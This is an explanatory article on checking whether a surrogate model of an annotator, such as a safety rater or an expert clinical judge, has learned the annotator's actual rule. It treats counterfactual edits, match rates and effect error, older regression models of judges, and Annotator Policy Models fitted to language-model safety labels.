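# Testing a model of an annotator with counterfactual edits

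## What the test measures and why held-out accuracy is not enough

In machine learning, an annotator is a person, a pool of people or a language model that labels items. For example, an annotator might mark a chatbot's answers safe or unsafe, or rate restaurant reviews from one to five stars. Every annotator follows some rule, stated or not, for choosing labels, and this rule is called the annotator policy. A surrogate is a model that predicts an annotator's labels. Some surrogates learn from past labels, while others are language models prompted to label as the annotator would.

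Asking annotators to describe their policy is unreliable. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren et al., 2026) cites psychological research in which people often could not report accurately how they had reached a decision, and similar doubts apply to the reasoning that language models write out. A surrogate model avoids this problem because it needs only the labels. But someone still has to check whether it has learned the annotator's rule or a different one that usually gives the same answers.

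The most common reason to build a surrogate is that human labels are slow and expensive to collect. Researchers therefore let language models label in people's place, and statisticians have devised tests of when this is acceptable. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) leaves out each human annotator in turn and compares how well that person and the language model agree with the remaining annotators. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to datasets in which different people labelled different items. It takes a small panel of human labels for each item, replaces one with the language model's label, and checks that agreement within the panel does not fall by more than a set margin. Of 201 pairings of a language model with a dataset, 71 passed, and 95 passed when each model used its best prompting technique.

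Surrogates also help explain why annotators disagree. Oesterling and colleagues had five language models label the same texts about drugs and weapons, and any two models gave conflicting labels on 10 to 20 per cent of the texts. A readable surrogate for each annotator (theirs are called Annotator Policy Models) can help show whether an annotator misunderstood the task, read a vague instruction differently or holds different values.

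Developers also use surrogates to train other models. A reward model, for example, learns from human comparisons of answers to score new ones, and developers then train a language model to earn high scores. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) warn in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* that biases in the reward model may pass into the language model.

A surrogate that is right for the wrong reasons is good enough for someone who wants cheap labels for more items of the same sort, but not for someone who wants to know what the annotator cares about or for a developer who trains a language model on its scores. Training pushes the language model towards whatever the surrogate scores highly, including texts unlike any that the annotator labelled.

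A surrogate is usually checked by its held-out accuracy, the share of unedited items outside the training data on which it agrees with the annotator. Held-out items normally come from the same source as the training items, so features that are correlated in training are correlated in the held-out set too. A surrogate that relies on the wrong one of two correlated features therefore loses very little accuracy. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes the general problem. A training procedure is underspecified if many distinct models reach equivalent held-out performance, and a procedure that selects only for that performance will return an arbitrary one of them. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) produced such models on purpose by training several image models together and pushing each to rely on different features. This yielded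 three models that gave identical answers on most training and validation data but relied on different parts of the picture.

### The test in steps

The alternative is to change an item and see who reacts.

1. Take an item to which the surrogate and the annotator give the same label.
2. Make a counterfactual edit: a small change meant to alter one feature and leave the rest as it was.
3. Get the surrogate's label for the edited version.
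4. Get the annotator's label for the edited version, as a fresh judgement.
5. Compare the two new labels with the old one.

A change of label between the original and the edited version is a flip. With two possible labels there are four outcomes.

| Surrogate | Annotator | What the outcome suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Flips | Flips | Both respond to something in the edit |
| Flips | Stays | Spurious feature: it moves the surrogate but not the annotator |
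| Stays | Flips | Missed feature: it moves the annotator but not the surrogate |
| Stays | Stays | The feature matters to neither, or the edit was too slight to count |

"Spurious" here has a narrower, causal meaning than in everyday use. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2019), a feature is spurious if changing it would not affect whether the label applies. In a test of a surrogate, the annotator decides whether the label applies. If a rater marks every mention of a gun as unsafe, against the written guidelines, then mentioning a gun is not a spurious feature for a surrogate of that rater, because the surrogate has correctly copied the rater's bad habit.

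The first step matters because the table works only for items that the surrogate and the annotator initially label the same way. Suppose the surrogate labels the original safe and the annotator labels it unsafe. If the edit flips both labels, the two still disagree, and if it flips only one, they agree. With three or more labels, both may also change to different labels.

The simplest summary of many such trials is the match rate, the share of edited items on which surrogate and annotator give the same label. Write *s*(*x*′) for the surrogate's label on an edited item *x*′ and *a*(*x*′) for the annotator's:

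match rate = (number of edited items with *s*(*x*′) = *a*(*x*′)) ÷ (number of edited items)

Oesterling and colleagues use this measure for their surrogates. It closely resembles the "simulation precision" of Chen and colleagues, where people read a language model's explanation of one answer, infer the model's answers to related questions, and score a point for each correct inference.

Graded ratings call for something finer, because a surrogate may move in the right direction by the wrong amount. The effect error is the surrogate's predicted change minus the annotator's actual change:

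effect error = [*s*(*x*′) − *s*(*x*)] − [*a*(*x*′) − *a*(*x*)]

The measure adapts one that *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) uses to score methods for explaining neural networks. That error is the average distance between the effect a method predicts for an edit and the change in the network's output. Here the surrogate replaces the explanation method, and the annotator replaces the network. The CEBaB data suit both purposes. Crowdworkers edited 2,299 restaurant reviews to change what they said about the food, service, ambiance or noise while keeping everything else the same. With the originals, there were 15,089 texts, and five people rated each one.

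One of the paper's toy examples is a four-star review that praises the lobster and the decor but complains of a rude waiter. If the review is edited to make the lobster terrible, the human rating drops to two, a change of −2. A surrogate that gives the original 3.5 stars and the edited version 3 predicts a change of −0.5, so its effect error is −0.5 − (−2) = +1.5. If the waiter is made friendly instead, the human rating rises to five. If the surrogate stays at 3.5, its error is 0 − 1 = −1. The plain average of the two errors is +0.25, which is close to zero even though the surrogate was badly wrong both times. The average of the absolute values is 1.25, and this is the figure to report. A surrogate that rates every review half a star too low has an effect error of zero on every edit, because a constant offset doesn't affect the predicted change.

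### Weapons and instructions

An invented example shows how much held-out accuracy and match rate can differ. An annotator labels a text unsafe only if it gives harmful instructions, while the surrogate checks only whether it mentions weapons. Of 1,000 held-out texts, 450 have both features, 450 have neither, 50 mention weapons without giving instructions, and 50 give instructions without mentioning weapons. The surrogate is right about the first 900, so its held-out accuracy is 90 per cent. It also labels 500 texts unsafe, the same number as the annotator.

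Suppose a tester edits 100 of the texts that have both features. If the tester removes only the weapon, the surrogate's label flips on every text and the annotator's never does, so the match rate is zero. Removing only the instructions also gives a match rate of zero, because the annotator's label flips every time and the surrogate's never does. If the tester removes both, both labels flip on all 100 texts and the match rate is perfect, but the tester learns nothing because a surrogate with exactly the annotator's rule would have scored the same.

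An edit that removes two co-occurring features at once has the same flaw as the held-out set, where the two features are also usually present or absent together. An informative edit has to produce a text with one feature but not the other, which seldom occurs naturally. More data in which the features occur together will not help. If only two texts in 1,000 contained weapons without instructions or instructions without weapons, held-out accuracy would rise to 99.8 per cent, but both informative match rates would stay at zero.

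Tests based on agreement among people can also miss the fault. Suppose everyone in a pool of people applies the instructions rule, but each errs at random on one text in ten. Any two of them then agree on 82 per cent of texts (0.9 × 0.9, when neither errs, plus 0.1 × 0.1, when both do). The weapons surrogate also agrees with any one of them on 82 per cent, because it agrees nine times in ten on the 900 texts where the features go together and one time in ten on the other 100. Replacing a person on a panel with the surrogate therefore leaves agreement unchanged, and with enough texts the surrogate would pass the test of Omar and colleagues. Their test is meant to check whether a language model does as well as a typical annotator on the items at hand, so it can miss that the surrogate's errors all fall on the same kind of text while the people's errors are spread at random.

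A tester can sometimes pick out the 100 awkward texts from the held-out set. However, real texts that mention weapons but give no instructions will tend to differ from the rest in other ways (they may be news reports or scenes from novels), and any of those differences might explain the labels. Abraham and colleagues similarly note that pairs of restaurant reviews that differ only in the food do not normally occur, so someone has to write them.

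Counterfactual edits need to be thorough because a feature can leave traces all over a text. For a classifier of legal occupations, *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) has one language model change every sign of the subject's gender, including first names in e-mail addresses, while a second model judges each rewrite. If the edit missed a "Mrs", the classifier could still use the subject's original gender.

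Minimal edits became an established tool in language processing in 2020. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) made small edits by hand to test items from ten existing datasets, usually changing the correct label. Models did up to 25 per cent worse on the edited items. Kaushik and colleagues (online 2019, in print 2020) paid crowdworkers to reverse the sentiment of film reviews without making needless changes. One classifier's accuracy fell from 79.3 per cent on the original reviews to 55.7 per cent on the revised ones. Kaushik and colleagues called the revised reviews counterfactually augmented data, and found that adding them to the training set made models less sensitive to spurious features. Researchers soon used language models to do much of the writing, as in *CORE* (Dixit, Paranjape and colleagues, 2022). The models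 still sometimes make mistakes. When a human reviewer audited 100 machine-written edits for *UNMASK* (2026), six had failed to keep the label they should have kept.

### Edits that should change the label and edits that should not

The early work compared a model's output with a correct label. A test of a surrogate compares it with the annotator's response instead, and the tester has to guess beforehand which edits will change that response. The test needs both edits that change the response and edits that don't. Two more surrogates, tested on the same 1,000 texts and the same 100 edited texts, show why. One calls a text unsafe only if it has both weapons and instructions, and the other calls a text unsafe if it has either.

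| Surrogate calls a text unsafe if it has | Held-out accuracy | Match rate, weapon removed | Match rate, instructions removed | Match rate, both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 90% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Weapons and instructions | 95% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Weapons or instructions | 95% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Instructions (the annotator's rule) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Removing the weapon should leave the label unchanged. If a tester made only this kind of edit, the "or" surrogate would get a perfect score, even though it still labels a text unsafe when only the instructions are removed. Removing the instructions should change the label, but a tester who made only that edit would give a perfect score to the "and" surrogate, which labels harmful instructions safe whenever no weapon appears. The table also shows why a single pooled match rate is hard to interpret. In a test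 with 50 removals of both features, 25 of the weapon alone and 25 of the instructions alone, the weapons surrogate scores 50 per cent. Without the 50 uninformative removals of both features, it scores zero.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2020), which introduced a checklist for testing language models, borrowed two kinds of test from software testing. An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the label, and a directional expectation test makes one that should shift the label in a particular direction. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) defined the two corresponding failures for image models. In the first, a small change alters the model's prediction while the true label stays the same. In the second, a small change alters the label that people give but not the model's prediction, as when changing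 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5.

Fixing the first failure can cause the second. Tramèr and colleagues examined a digit classifier that was mathematically guaranteed to keep the correct label on 87 per cent of test images under any change below a certain size. They then edited images by hand, staying within that size, to try to change what people saw. The classifier agreed with people on 12 per cent of the edited images. The guarantee held, but it contributed to the disagreement because it covered changes that should have altered the classifier's label.

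Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, used both kinds of edit to test language models that write peer reviews. Some edits damaged a paper's logic, for instance by inflating a win over text-only systems into a win over all existing models. Others changed only surface features, such as spelling or layout, and gave a baseline for how much reviews vary when the logic is unchanged. The logical flaws had no significant effect on the reviews. This is strong evidence against the systems as reviewers, but it would not show whether they are good surrogates for human reviewers, because the expected drop comes from a definition of sound research and not from human reviewers' reports on the same damaged papers. If human reviewers also overlook the flaws, the systems are faithful surrogates even though they are poor reviewers.

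Dong and Qin (2026) found in *Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms* that having both kinds of edit is still no guarantee. They worked with networks of points and weighted links, where the task is to pick the links that join all the points at the lowest total weight. No annotator is needed, because one can prove mathematically which edits change the answer. Attaching new material by a single link never changes the right answer for the original links, but attaching it by two links can, as can lowering a weight inside the original network.

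Training a model to ignore material attached by one link reduced its mistaken changes from 2.91 per cent of cases to between 0.52 and 2.02 per cent, depending on the training method. Its response to lowered weights stayed near 99.5 per cent, so a tester who checked only that for side effects would have seen an improvement with no drawback. But the model had partly learned to ignore attached material in general, so its response to material attached by two links, where the answer did change, fell from 97.6 per cent to between 66.0 and 79.0 per cent.

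The design lesson also applies to text, although the percentages shouldn't be, since they come from synthetic graphs. Suppose the edits meant to leave the label unchanged all append a sentence, and the edits meant to change it all delete one. A surrogate that ignores the end of a text would pass both, so some of the appended sentences ought to contain harmful instructions.

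## Regression models of clinicians and other expert judges

In the 1950s psychologists began to build surrogates of individual experts with regression, the standard statistical method for predicting one quantity from several others. Most of their annotators were clinicians, who estimated things like a patient's intelligence from test results. Psychologists call each piece of information a judge sees a cue, and a case written as a list of cue values a profile. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, traces the idea of modelling judges this way to a 1923 article in which Henry Wallace, later Vice-President under Roosevelt, proposed using such models to analyse what goes on in a corn judge's mind.

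The American psychologist Kenneth Hammond published models of clinicians in 1955. *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making* (Dhami and Mumpower, 2018) describes the study, in which ten clinicians estimated the IQs of 78 patients from Rorschach inkblot tests. Hammond fitted a separate model to each clinician's estimates for 39 patients, then used it to predict that clinician's estimates for the other 39. The median correlation between the predictions and the clinicians' estimates was .85. The estimates themselves correlated only .47 with the patients' IQ scores, or .64 when the clinicians could also read what the patients had said.

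### A judgement as a weighted sum

Paul Hoffman of the Oregon Research Institute set out the reasoning behind such models. Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, first restricted the task. Every case had to consist of the same cues, each recorded as a number or an ordered category, and the judge could see nothing else. The model then treats the judgement *J* as a weighted sum of the cues:

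*J* = *A*₁*X*₁ + *A*₂*X*₂ + … + *A*ₖ*X*ₖ

The *X*s are the cue values and the *A*s are the weights. Regression finds the weights that make the sum correlate as highly as possible with the judge's ratings, and that correlation, *R*, measures how good the model is. If the analyst first rescales all the cues to the same mean and spread, the weights can be compared with one another and are called beta coefficients (β).

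Two of Hoffman's judges rated the intelligence of 100 people from profiles of nine cues, and rated the same profiles again several days later. The regression models correlated .948 with Judge 15's ratings and .829 with Judge 18's. On separate profiles that Hoffman had set aside for checking, the correlations were .937 and .837.

The repeated ratings give a noise ceiling, the highest correlation a surrogate could reach with a judge who does not always give the same rating twice. Judge 15's two sets of ratings correlated .876 and Judge 18's .836. The ceiling is the square root of that correlation, .936 for Judge 15 and .914 for Judge 18. The model of Judge 15 had reached the ceiling, while the model of Judge 18 left 17.7 per cent of the repeatable variation unexplained.

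Hoffman also asked the judges to divide 100 points among the cues according to how much each had mattered. Judge 18's points agreed closely with the weights in the model. Judge 15's points differed markedly from the weights on three of the nine cues, even though the model predicted this judge's judgments almost perfectly. Either Judge 15 lacked insight or the model had the wrong weights, and the high correlation is consistent with both explanations.

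### Paramorphic models

Hoffman called his regression model of Judge 15 "paramorphic", meaning that it reproduces the judge's judgements but is not meant to describe how the judge makes them. He did not claim that Judge 15 multiplied nine numbers by nine weights and added them up. The term comes from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite have the same chemical formula, since both are calcium carbonate, but their crystals have different structures, which the formula does not describe.

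Hoffman showed that even a perfect fit would prove little about how a judge combines two cues, *X* and *Y*. The rules *J* = *X* + *Y* and *J* = √(*X*² + *Y*² + 2*XY*) give the same answer whenever *X* + *Y* is not negative, because the expression under the root is (*X* + *Y*)². No set of such judgements could reveal which rule the judge was computing.

This ambiguity is harmless for a surrogate, because both rules would respond in the same way to any edit that keeps the sum from going negative. Ambiguity is more serious when two models agree on the cases a psychologist collected but disagree on others.

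Hoffman's Psychologist D may have described a more complicated method than D used. D rated people's sociability from eight personality scales and said that some scales counted only in pairs. Hoffman turned the description into a model with interaction and nonlinear terms, and its predictions correlated .88 with D's ratings. The predictions of a plain weighted sum of the scales correlated .91. Hoffman remarked that perhaps people like to think of themselves as more complex than they are.

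That may be so, but the comparison is weak evidence. Dawes explains that a weighted sum works well whenever higher values of each cue push the judgement in a consistent direction, even if the true relationship is not a straight line. A better test of D's account would be to raise one scale of a pair and see whether the effect depends on the value of the other. Analysis of variance suits this test because it can separate the joint effects of cues from their individual effects. In *Analyzing the Expert Judge*, Slovic (1968) applied it to two stockbrokers who rated the growth potential of stocks based on 11 factors, and found that both relied substantially on combinations of factors.

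Some psychologists were less cautious than Hoffman. Hammond and colleagues, quoted by Dhami and Mumpower, concluded in 1964 that clinicians' inferences were nearly identical with regression "both in function and in content". Hammond later counted this emphasis on regression among his own mistakes.

### A weight for a cue the judge never saw

Even someone who wants only to know which cues matter, and not how the judge combines them, has to be careful with the weights. With two rescaled cues, the beta coefficients depend on just three correlations. Write *r*₀₁ and *r*₀₂ for each cue's correlation with the judgement, and *r*₁₂ for the correlation between the cues:

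β₁ = (*r*₀₁ − *r*₀₂*r*₁₂) ÷ (1 − *r*₁₂²)

β₂ = (*r*₀₂ − *r*₀₁*r*₁₂) ÷ (1 − *r*₁₂²)

In an example Hoffman took from a statistics textbook, the first cue correlates .400 with the judgement, the second correlates .000, and the cues correlate .707 with each other. Since .707² is .5, β₁ is .400 ÷ .5 = .800, and β₂ is −(.400 × .707) ÷ .5 = −.566. The second cue has a large negative weight although it doesn't correlate with the judgement. Statisticians call such a cue a suppressor. Subtracting it removes the part of the first cue that is unrelated to the judgement, and *R* rises from .400 to .566.

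The formulas do not record what the judge looked at. Hoffman pointed out that β₂ would be −.566 even if the judge had never seen the second cue, and that an analyst could add all sorts of cues after the judgments were made and find that some had sizeable weights.

This can happen with two hypothetical teachers, Ann and Ben, who rate pupils' mathematical ability. The two cues are the score on a wordy mathematics test, which reflects calculation and reading equally, and the score on a reading test. Ann sees both scores and marks down good readers because she thinks the wording helped them. Ben never sees the reading scores and rates pupils by a separate score for pure calculation. Their ratings can have exactly the same correlations with the two cues, in which case regression gives both teachers the same weights. But if a tester raises only the reading score on a profile, Ann's rating falls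 and Ben's stays the same.

Hoffman proposed replacing beta coefficients with relative weights, which add up to 1:

relative weight = (β × the cue's correlation with the judgement) ÷ *R*²

In the example, the first cue's relative weight is (.800 × .400) ÷ .320 = 1.000 and the second's is (−.566 × .000) ÷ .320 = .000. The zero is correct for Ben, who never sees the reading score, but wrong for Ann, whose ratings depend on it. A surrogate that used the relative weights would miss that dependence. No formula based on these three correlations can give the correct weights for both teachers.

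Hoffman then argued that a cue the judge ignores gets no relative weight, even if it is highly correlated with a cue the judge uses. Suppose a judge is given people's high-school ratings and their fathers' IQs, but estimates their intelligence from the school rating alone. The school rating correlates .80 with the judgement and .90 with the father's IQ. If the father's IQ is related to the judgement only through the school rating, its correlation with the judgement is .80 × .90 = .72. The numerator of its beta coefficient is then .72 − (.80 × .90) = 0, so its relative weight is also 0.

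The argument is correct, but it assumes the correlations are exact. If the father's IQ happens to correlate .75 with the judgement in the cases at hand, the numerator is .03. The denominator is 1 − .81 = .19, so β is .16 and the relative weight is 18 per cent, even though the judge ignored this cue. In a sample of 100 profiles, chance would produce an error at least this large, in either direction, about one time in four. The more closely the cues are correlated, the smaller the denominator and the more it magnifies such errors.

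### Constructed profiles

An experimenter can avoid this difficulty by writing the profiles instead of collecting them. If high and low values of each cue appear equally often with high and low values of every other cue, the cues do not correlate. When *r*₁₂ is zero, the formulas reduce to β₁ = *r*₀₁ and β₂ = *r*₀₂, so neither cue can act as a suppressor. In such a set, Ann's ratings would correlate negatively with the reading score and Ben's would not. The judge who ignores the father's IQ would give the same estimates whether it was high or low.

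This general approach to studying judges became known as policy capturing, or judgement analysis. Dhami and Mumpower describe a typical example, in which 81 British judges made bail decisions on 41 invented cases. Each case had nine cues, such as the seriousness of the offence and the strength of the defendant's ties to the community. Seven of the cases were repeats, included to measure how consistent each judge was, and the researchers held back another seven to test the models.

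When two profiles differ in a single cue, one is a counterfactual edit of the other, so the four-outcome table in the previous section applies to the judge's and the model's reactions. However, policy capturing generally uses constructed profiles to fit a model, not to test one already fitted to natural cases.

In 1978 Ruth Phelps and James Shanteau had seven expert livestock judges rate the breeding quality of gilts (young female pigs) from written profiles and from photographs. *A note on determining the number of cues used in judgment analysis* (Beckstead, 2007) reports the design and results. Each judge rated 128 profiles in which 11 features varied independently. The judges also rated eight photographs, first for breeding quality and then on the same 11 features, and went through the photographs twice. Phelps and Shanteau counted a judge as using a feature if its effect was statistically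 significant. By that measure the judges used an average of 10.1 features with the profiles and 0.9 with the photographs.

Phelps and Shanteau attributed this result to correlations among the features of real pigs. An expert may use many features, but if they vary together, a statistical analysis cannot separate their effects. This explanation is plausible, and if it is right, models fitted to natural cases make experts' judgments look simpler than they are.

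Beckstead attributes the difference in the number of significant features to sample size. The profiles gave 128 judgements per judge and the photographs only 16, and with so few judgements even a strong effect can fail to reach significance. Beckstead recalculated the results as effect sizes, the share of variation in the ratings associated with each feature. For Judge 2, the median effect size was .321 with the profiles and .310 with the photographs, yet nine features were significant with the profiles and none with the photographs. Across the seven judges, 35 of the 77 effects were larger with the photographs.

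This undermines the count of 0.9 but does not show that the judges used all the features in the photographs. Small samples tend to inflate effect sizes, and eight animals are too few to separate the effects of 11 features. The experiment shows that experts can respond to about ten features when these vary independently, but not how many they use when looking at a pig.

The same caution applies to any claim that a judge ignores a cue. Beckstead cites a study in which 26 psychiatrists decided whether to prescribe haloperidol based on eight symptoms. When the same decisions were analyzed at different significance thresholds, the psychiatrists appeared to use an average of 2.4 symptoms at .05, 1.9 at .01 and 1.0 at .001. A surrogate that drops every cue without a significant weight will miss features that influence the annotator, especially if the annotator has rated only a few cases.

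### Whether constructed cases are fair to the judge

Hammond's teacher, Egon Brunswik, had already objected to experiments that vary correlated cues independently. He argued that just as psychologists sample people in order to generalise about people, they must sample the situations in which people judge in order to generalise about judgement. He called this representative design. An experimenter who varies 11 features of a pig independently will probably describe some pigs that no farmer has ever seen, and experts may not judge these as they would judge real ones.

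Brunswik thought that people cope with unreliable cues by substituting one for another, as a clinician does when patients with the same illness show different symptoms. Hammond argued that psychologists could study this skill only with representative cases. A judge who has learned that either of two symptoms can indicate an illness may behave differently when an experimenter makes the symptoms unrelated, even if the cases don't look odd.

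Hammond suggested, as a compromise, that the experimenter may construct the cases if the cues have the same ranges and correlations as in the judge's normal surroundings. Dhami and Mumpower give the example of 21 highway engineers who judged the safety of 40 highways from ten cues. The researchers took the values and correlations of eight cues from highway department records and measured the other two from videotapes.

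The compromise makes the cases realistic but also brings back the correlations between cues that made the weights uncertain. Using more cases can make up for this, but it takes the judge longer. Beckstead cites a recommendation of at least 50 cases for four to ten uncorrelated cues, and an estimate that most judges can manage 40 to 75 cases an hour. If one cue correlates .90 with another, an analyst needs about five times as many cases to estimate its weight equally precisely, so an hour of judging becomes about five hours.

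A review of 143 studies found that few researchers had followed Brunswik by either sampling real cases or building artificial ones that matched them. *Studies Reviewed in Part II* (Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage, 2022) lists the studies and notes whether the cases in each were real or constructed. Hammond admitted that he had also strayed from Brunswik's method, for fear of ending up "isolated and ostracized".

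The defence of constructed profiles is that they can show which of two cues moves the judge, even if the two nearly always vary together in real cases. Representative cases are poor material for that question, though they are the right material for finding out how often a surrogate will err in ordinary use. Brunswik's worry remains, since the judge may follow a different policy on strange profiles. An experimenter could test this by fitting a model to constructed profiles and using it to predict the same judge's ratings of real cases. Bad predictions would justify the worry, but good ones would be weaker evidence against it, because a model with the wrong weights can also predict ratings of real cases well.

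### Why rough weights predict well

Psychologists had found that a regression model of a judge usually predicted outcomes, such as students' later grades, better than the judge did. The usual explanation was that the model captured the judge's underlying policy without the inconsistency. If so, weights taken from the judge should predict better than arbitrary ones. Dawes and a colleague, Corrigan, tested this by giving each cue a weight of random size and fixing only its direction. They made 10,000 such models for each of five tasks and also tried a model with equal weights. The figures are correlations with the true outcome.

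| What the judges had to predict | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis in patients | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 |
| Students' grades (judges from Illinois) | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 |
| Students' grades (judges from Oregon) | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 |
| Later faculty ratings of students | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 |

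Random weights did better than the judges' own weights in three of the five tasks, and equal weights did better in all five. The models' success was therefore not evidence that they had captured anything distinctive about the judges. Their accuracy depended on including the right cues and giving each cue's weight the right sign.

These correlations are with outcomes and not with the judges' own ratings, so they do not directly measure how well a rough model would do as a surrogate. But the reason for them is mathematical and applies to both. Dawes describes the best set of weights as lying on a "flat maximum", meaning that weights some distance from the best ones give almost the same results. For instance, *X* + 2*Y* and 2*X* + *Y* correlate .80 even when *X* and *Y* are unrelated. If *X* and *Y* have equal spread and correlate *r* with each other, the general formula is:

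correlation between *X* + 2*Y* and 2*X* + *Y* = (4 + 5*r*) ÷ (5 + 4*r*)

This gives .93 when *r* is .5 and .99 when *r* is .9. Suppose a judge cares twice as much about *Y* as about *X*, and a surrogate reverses those weights. If the cues correlate .9 and the best possible model would correlate .95 with the judge's ratings, the surrogate will correlate .94. Few researchers would notice the difference, and fewer would guess that the surrogate had reversed the judge's priorities.

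Hall and Oppenheimer (2015), in *Error Parsing*, note a related problem with a measure of a judge's knowledge used by Hammond's followers. The measure is the correlation between the predictions of two models, one fitted to the judge's judgments and the other to the true outcomes. The correlations between the cues can affect this measure more than the judge's weights do.

Beckstead nevertheless holds that the strongest evidence for a model of judgement is its ability to predict future decisions. This is a better test than counting significant weights, but it can reveal the reversed surrogate's error only if *X* and *Y* vary separately in the future cases. An edit can change one cue without the other. If a tester raises *Y* by one unit and leaves *X* alone, the judge's rating rises by two and the surrogate's by one, an effect error of −1. If the tester raises *X* instead, the effect error is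 +1. Both errors stay the same however closely the cues correlate in the original cases.

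## Annotator Policy Models: a safety rater's rules tested by editing the text

Hoffman could fit a regression to a judge because every case came as a short list of cues. A chatbot's answer doesn't come with such a list, so anyone modeling a safety rater this way must first decide which features of a text count as cues and then find them in thousands of texts. Oesterling and colleagues, a team based mostly at Apple, used language models for both steps. Their Annotator Policy Models, mentioned earlier, are small, readable models, each fitted to one annotator. The team then edited texts to test whether each model and its annotator reacted the same way.

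### From texts to concepts

The cues came from BeaverTails, a public collection of questions to a chatbot and its answers, with each pair labelled safe or unsafe. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, listed the safety-relevant words and phrases in the texts. The team turned each phrase into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for phrases with similar meanings, and used the embeddings to drop near-duplicates and group the rest. GPT-4o then named the groups. For example, it named the group containing "bullets" and "gunpowder" "ammunition". This produced a vocabulary of 483 concepts.

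To find the concepts in a text, the team compared the text's embedding with every concept's embedding and kept the closest matches, about ten per text on average. Each concept then counts as either present or absent, however close the match. Sparsemax, the function that sets the cut-off, takes all the scores into account at once. An edit that raises one concept's score can therefore remove another concept from the list, even if the words that put it there haven't changed.

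The concepts were supposed to record facts, such as that a text mentions a weapon, and leave the interpretation to the annotator, but only some of them do. The vocabulary includes "weaponry" and "drug types", but also "harm", "poor judgment", "unacceptability" and "offensive content". On a second dataset, WildGuardMix, "offensive content" has the largest weight in the published regression surrogates of both GPT-4o and Qwen3-4B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A reader learns very little about an annotator's policy from knowing that it objects to offensive content, because an edit that removed such content would probably change the label under almost any policy.

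The vocabulary also contains overlapping concepts, such as "weaponry", "weapons" and "firearms", or "substances", "materials and substances" and "chemical compounds". As with the psychologists' correlated cues, regression can divide the weight among these concepts in many ways that predict about equally well. GPT-4o's surrogate for BeaverTails gives "weaponry" its largest weight and leaves out "weapons", but that doesn't show that GPT-4o ignores weapons.

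### Regression and rules

Both kinds of surrogate rest on the assumption that people call a text unsafe because of something in it, but don't call a text safe because it mentions a harmless topic such as food. Each surrogate therefore starts from "safe" and changes to "unsafe" only if the concepts in the text provide enough evidence.

One version is logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability:

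*z* = *b* + *w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*c*ₖ

probability of "unsafe" = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−*z*))

Each *c* is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if absent. The weights *w* can't be negative. The bias *b*, the score of a text with no concepts, comes out below zero. With the usual cut-off, the surrogate labels a text unsafe when the probability exceeds 0.5.

The other version is a list of rules joined by "or", each made up of one or more concepts joined by "and". GPT-4o's list for BeaverTails has twelve rules. Under one, a text is unsafe if it contains weaponry; under another, it is unsafe if it contains both substances and drug consumption methods. The weaponry rule has no other condition and applies to 13.2 per cent of the texts, so the invented surrogate that labelled every mention of weapons unsafe was plausible.

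Some of the published rules seem to rely on proxies. On WildGuardMix, the rules for GPT-4o and Qwen3-4B both label a text unsafe if it contains "vaccination". Perhaps most of the texts about vaccines in that dataset spread false claims. If so, the rule would do well on held-out texts, but testing it on a harmless sentence about the childhood vaccination schedule would reveal the flaw.

### How often the surrogates agreed with the annotators

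The annotators were five language models, all well behind the best models of 2026. Each classified texts as safe or unsafe, without detailed guidelines. The BeaverTails texts came from the category for drugs, weapons and banned substances. The team also fitted surrogates to the human labels supplied with each dataset. The table gives held-out accuracy in per cent.

| Annotator | BeaverTails, regression | BeaverTails, rules | WildGuardMix, regression | WildGuardMix, rules |
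|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82 | 83 | 74 | 76 |
| GPT-4o | 81 | 81 | 74 | 77 |
| Qwen3-8B | 81 | 80 | 77 | 77 |
| Qwen3-4B | 76 | 73 | 79 | 80 |
| Qwen2-7B | 73 | 71 | 79 | 79 |
| Human labels supplied with the dataset | 90 | 91 | 76 | 77 |

In the abstract, Oesterling and colleagues give the accuracy as over 80 per cent. Five of the 20 figures for language models are above 80, all of them from BeaverTails and none above 83. Accuracy on the human labels fell by about 14 points in the move to WildGuardMix. Oesterling and colleagues describe the loss from that move as minimal, which is fair for the Qwen models, two of which did better on WildGuardMix.

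These are still respectable results for surrogates that a person can read in a minute, but overall accuracy doesn't show how many unsafe texts the rules miss. The rules for Qwen3-4B caught only 47 per cent of the BeaverTails texts that the model labelled unsafe, while those for GPT-4o caught 75 per cent. On WildGuardMix, no language model's rules caught more than 62 per cent.

High accuracy is also easier to reach when most labels are the same. The rules for Qwen2-7B on WildGuardMix identified only 48 per cent of the unsafe texts but agreed with the annotator on 79 per cent of all texts. Both figures can be true only if roughly 60 per cent or more of the labels were "safe", so a surrogate that labelled every text "safe" would have reached at least that accuracy.

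### Alice and Bob

Nobody knows a real annotator's true policy, so the team made two synthetic annotators whose policies differed in a known way. Both were GPT-4o, with "Alice" instructed to treat weapons as safe and "Bob" instructed to treat drugs as safe. The team fitted a surrogate to each one's labels and compared the concepts in the two surrogates. The concepts found only in Alice's surrogate all concerned drugs, and those found only in Bob's all concerned weapons.

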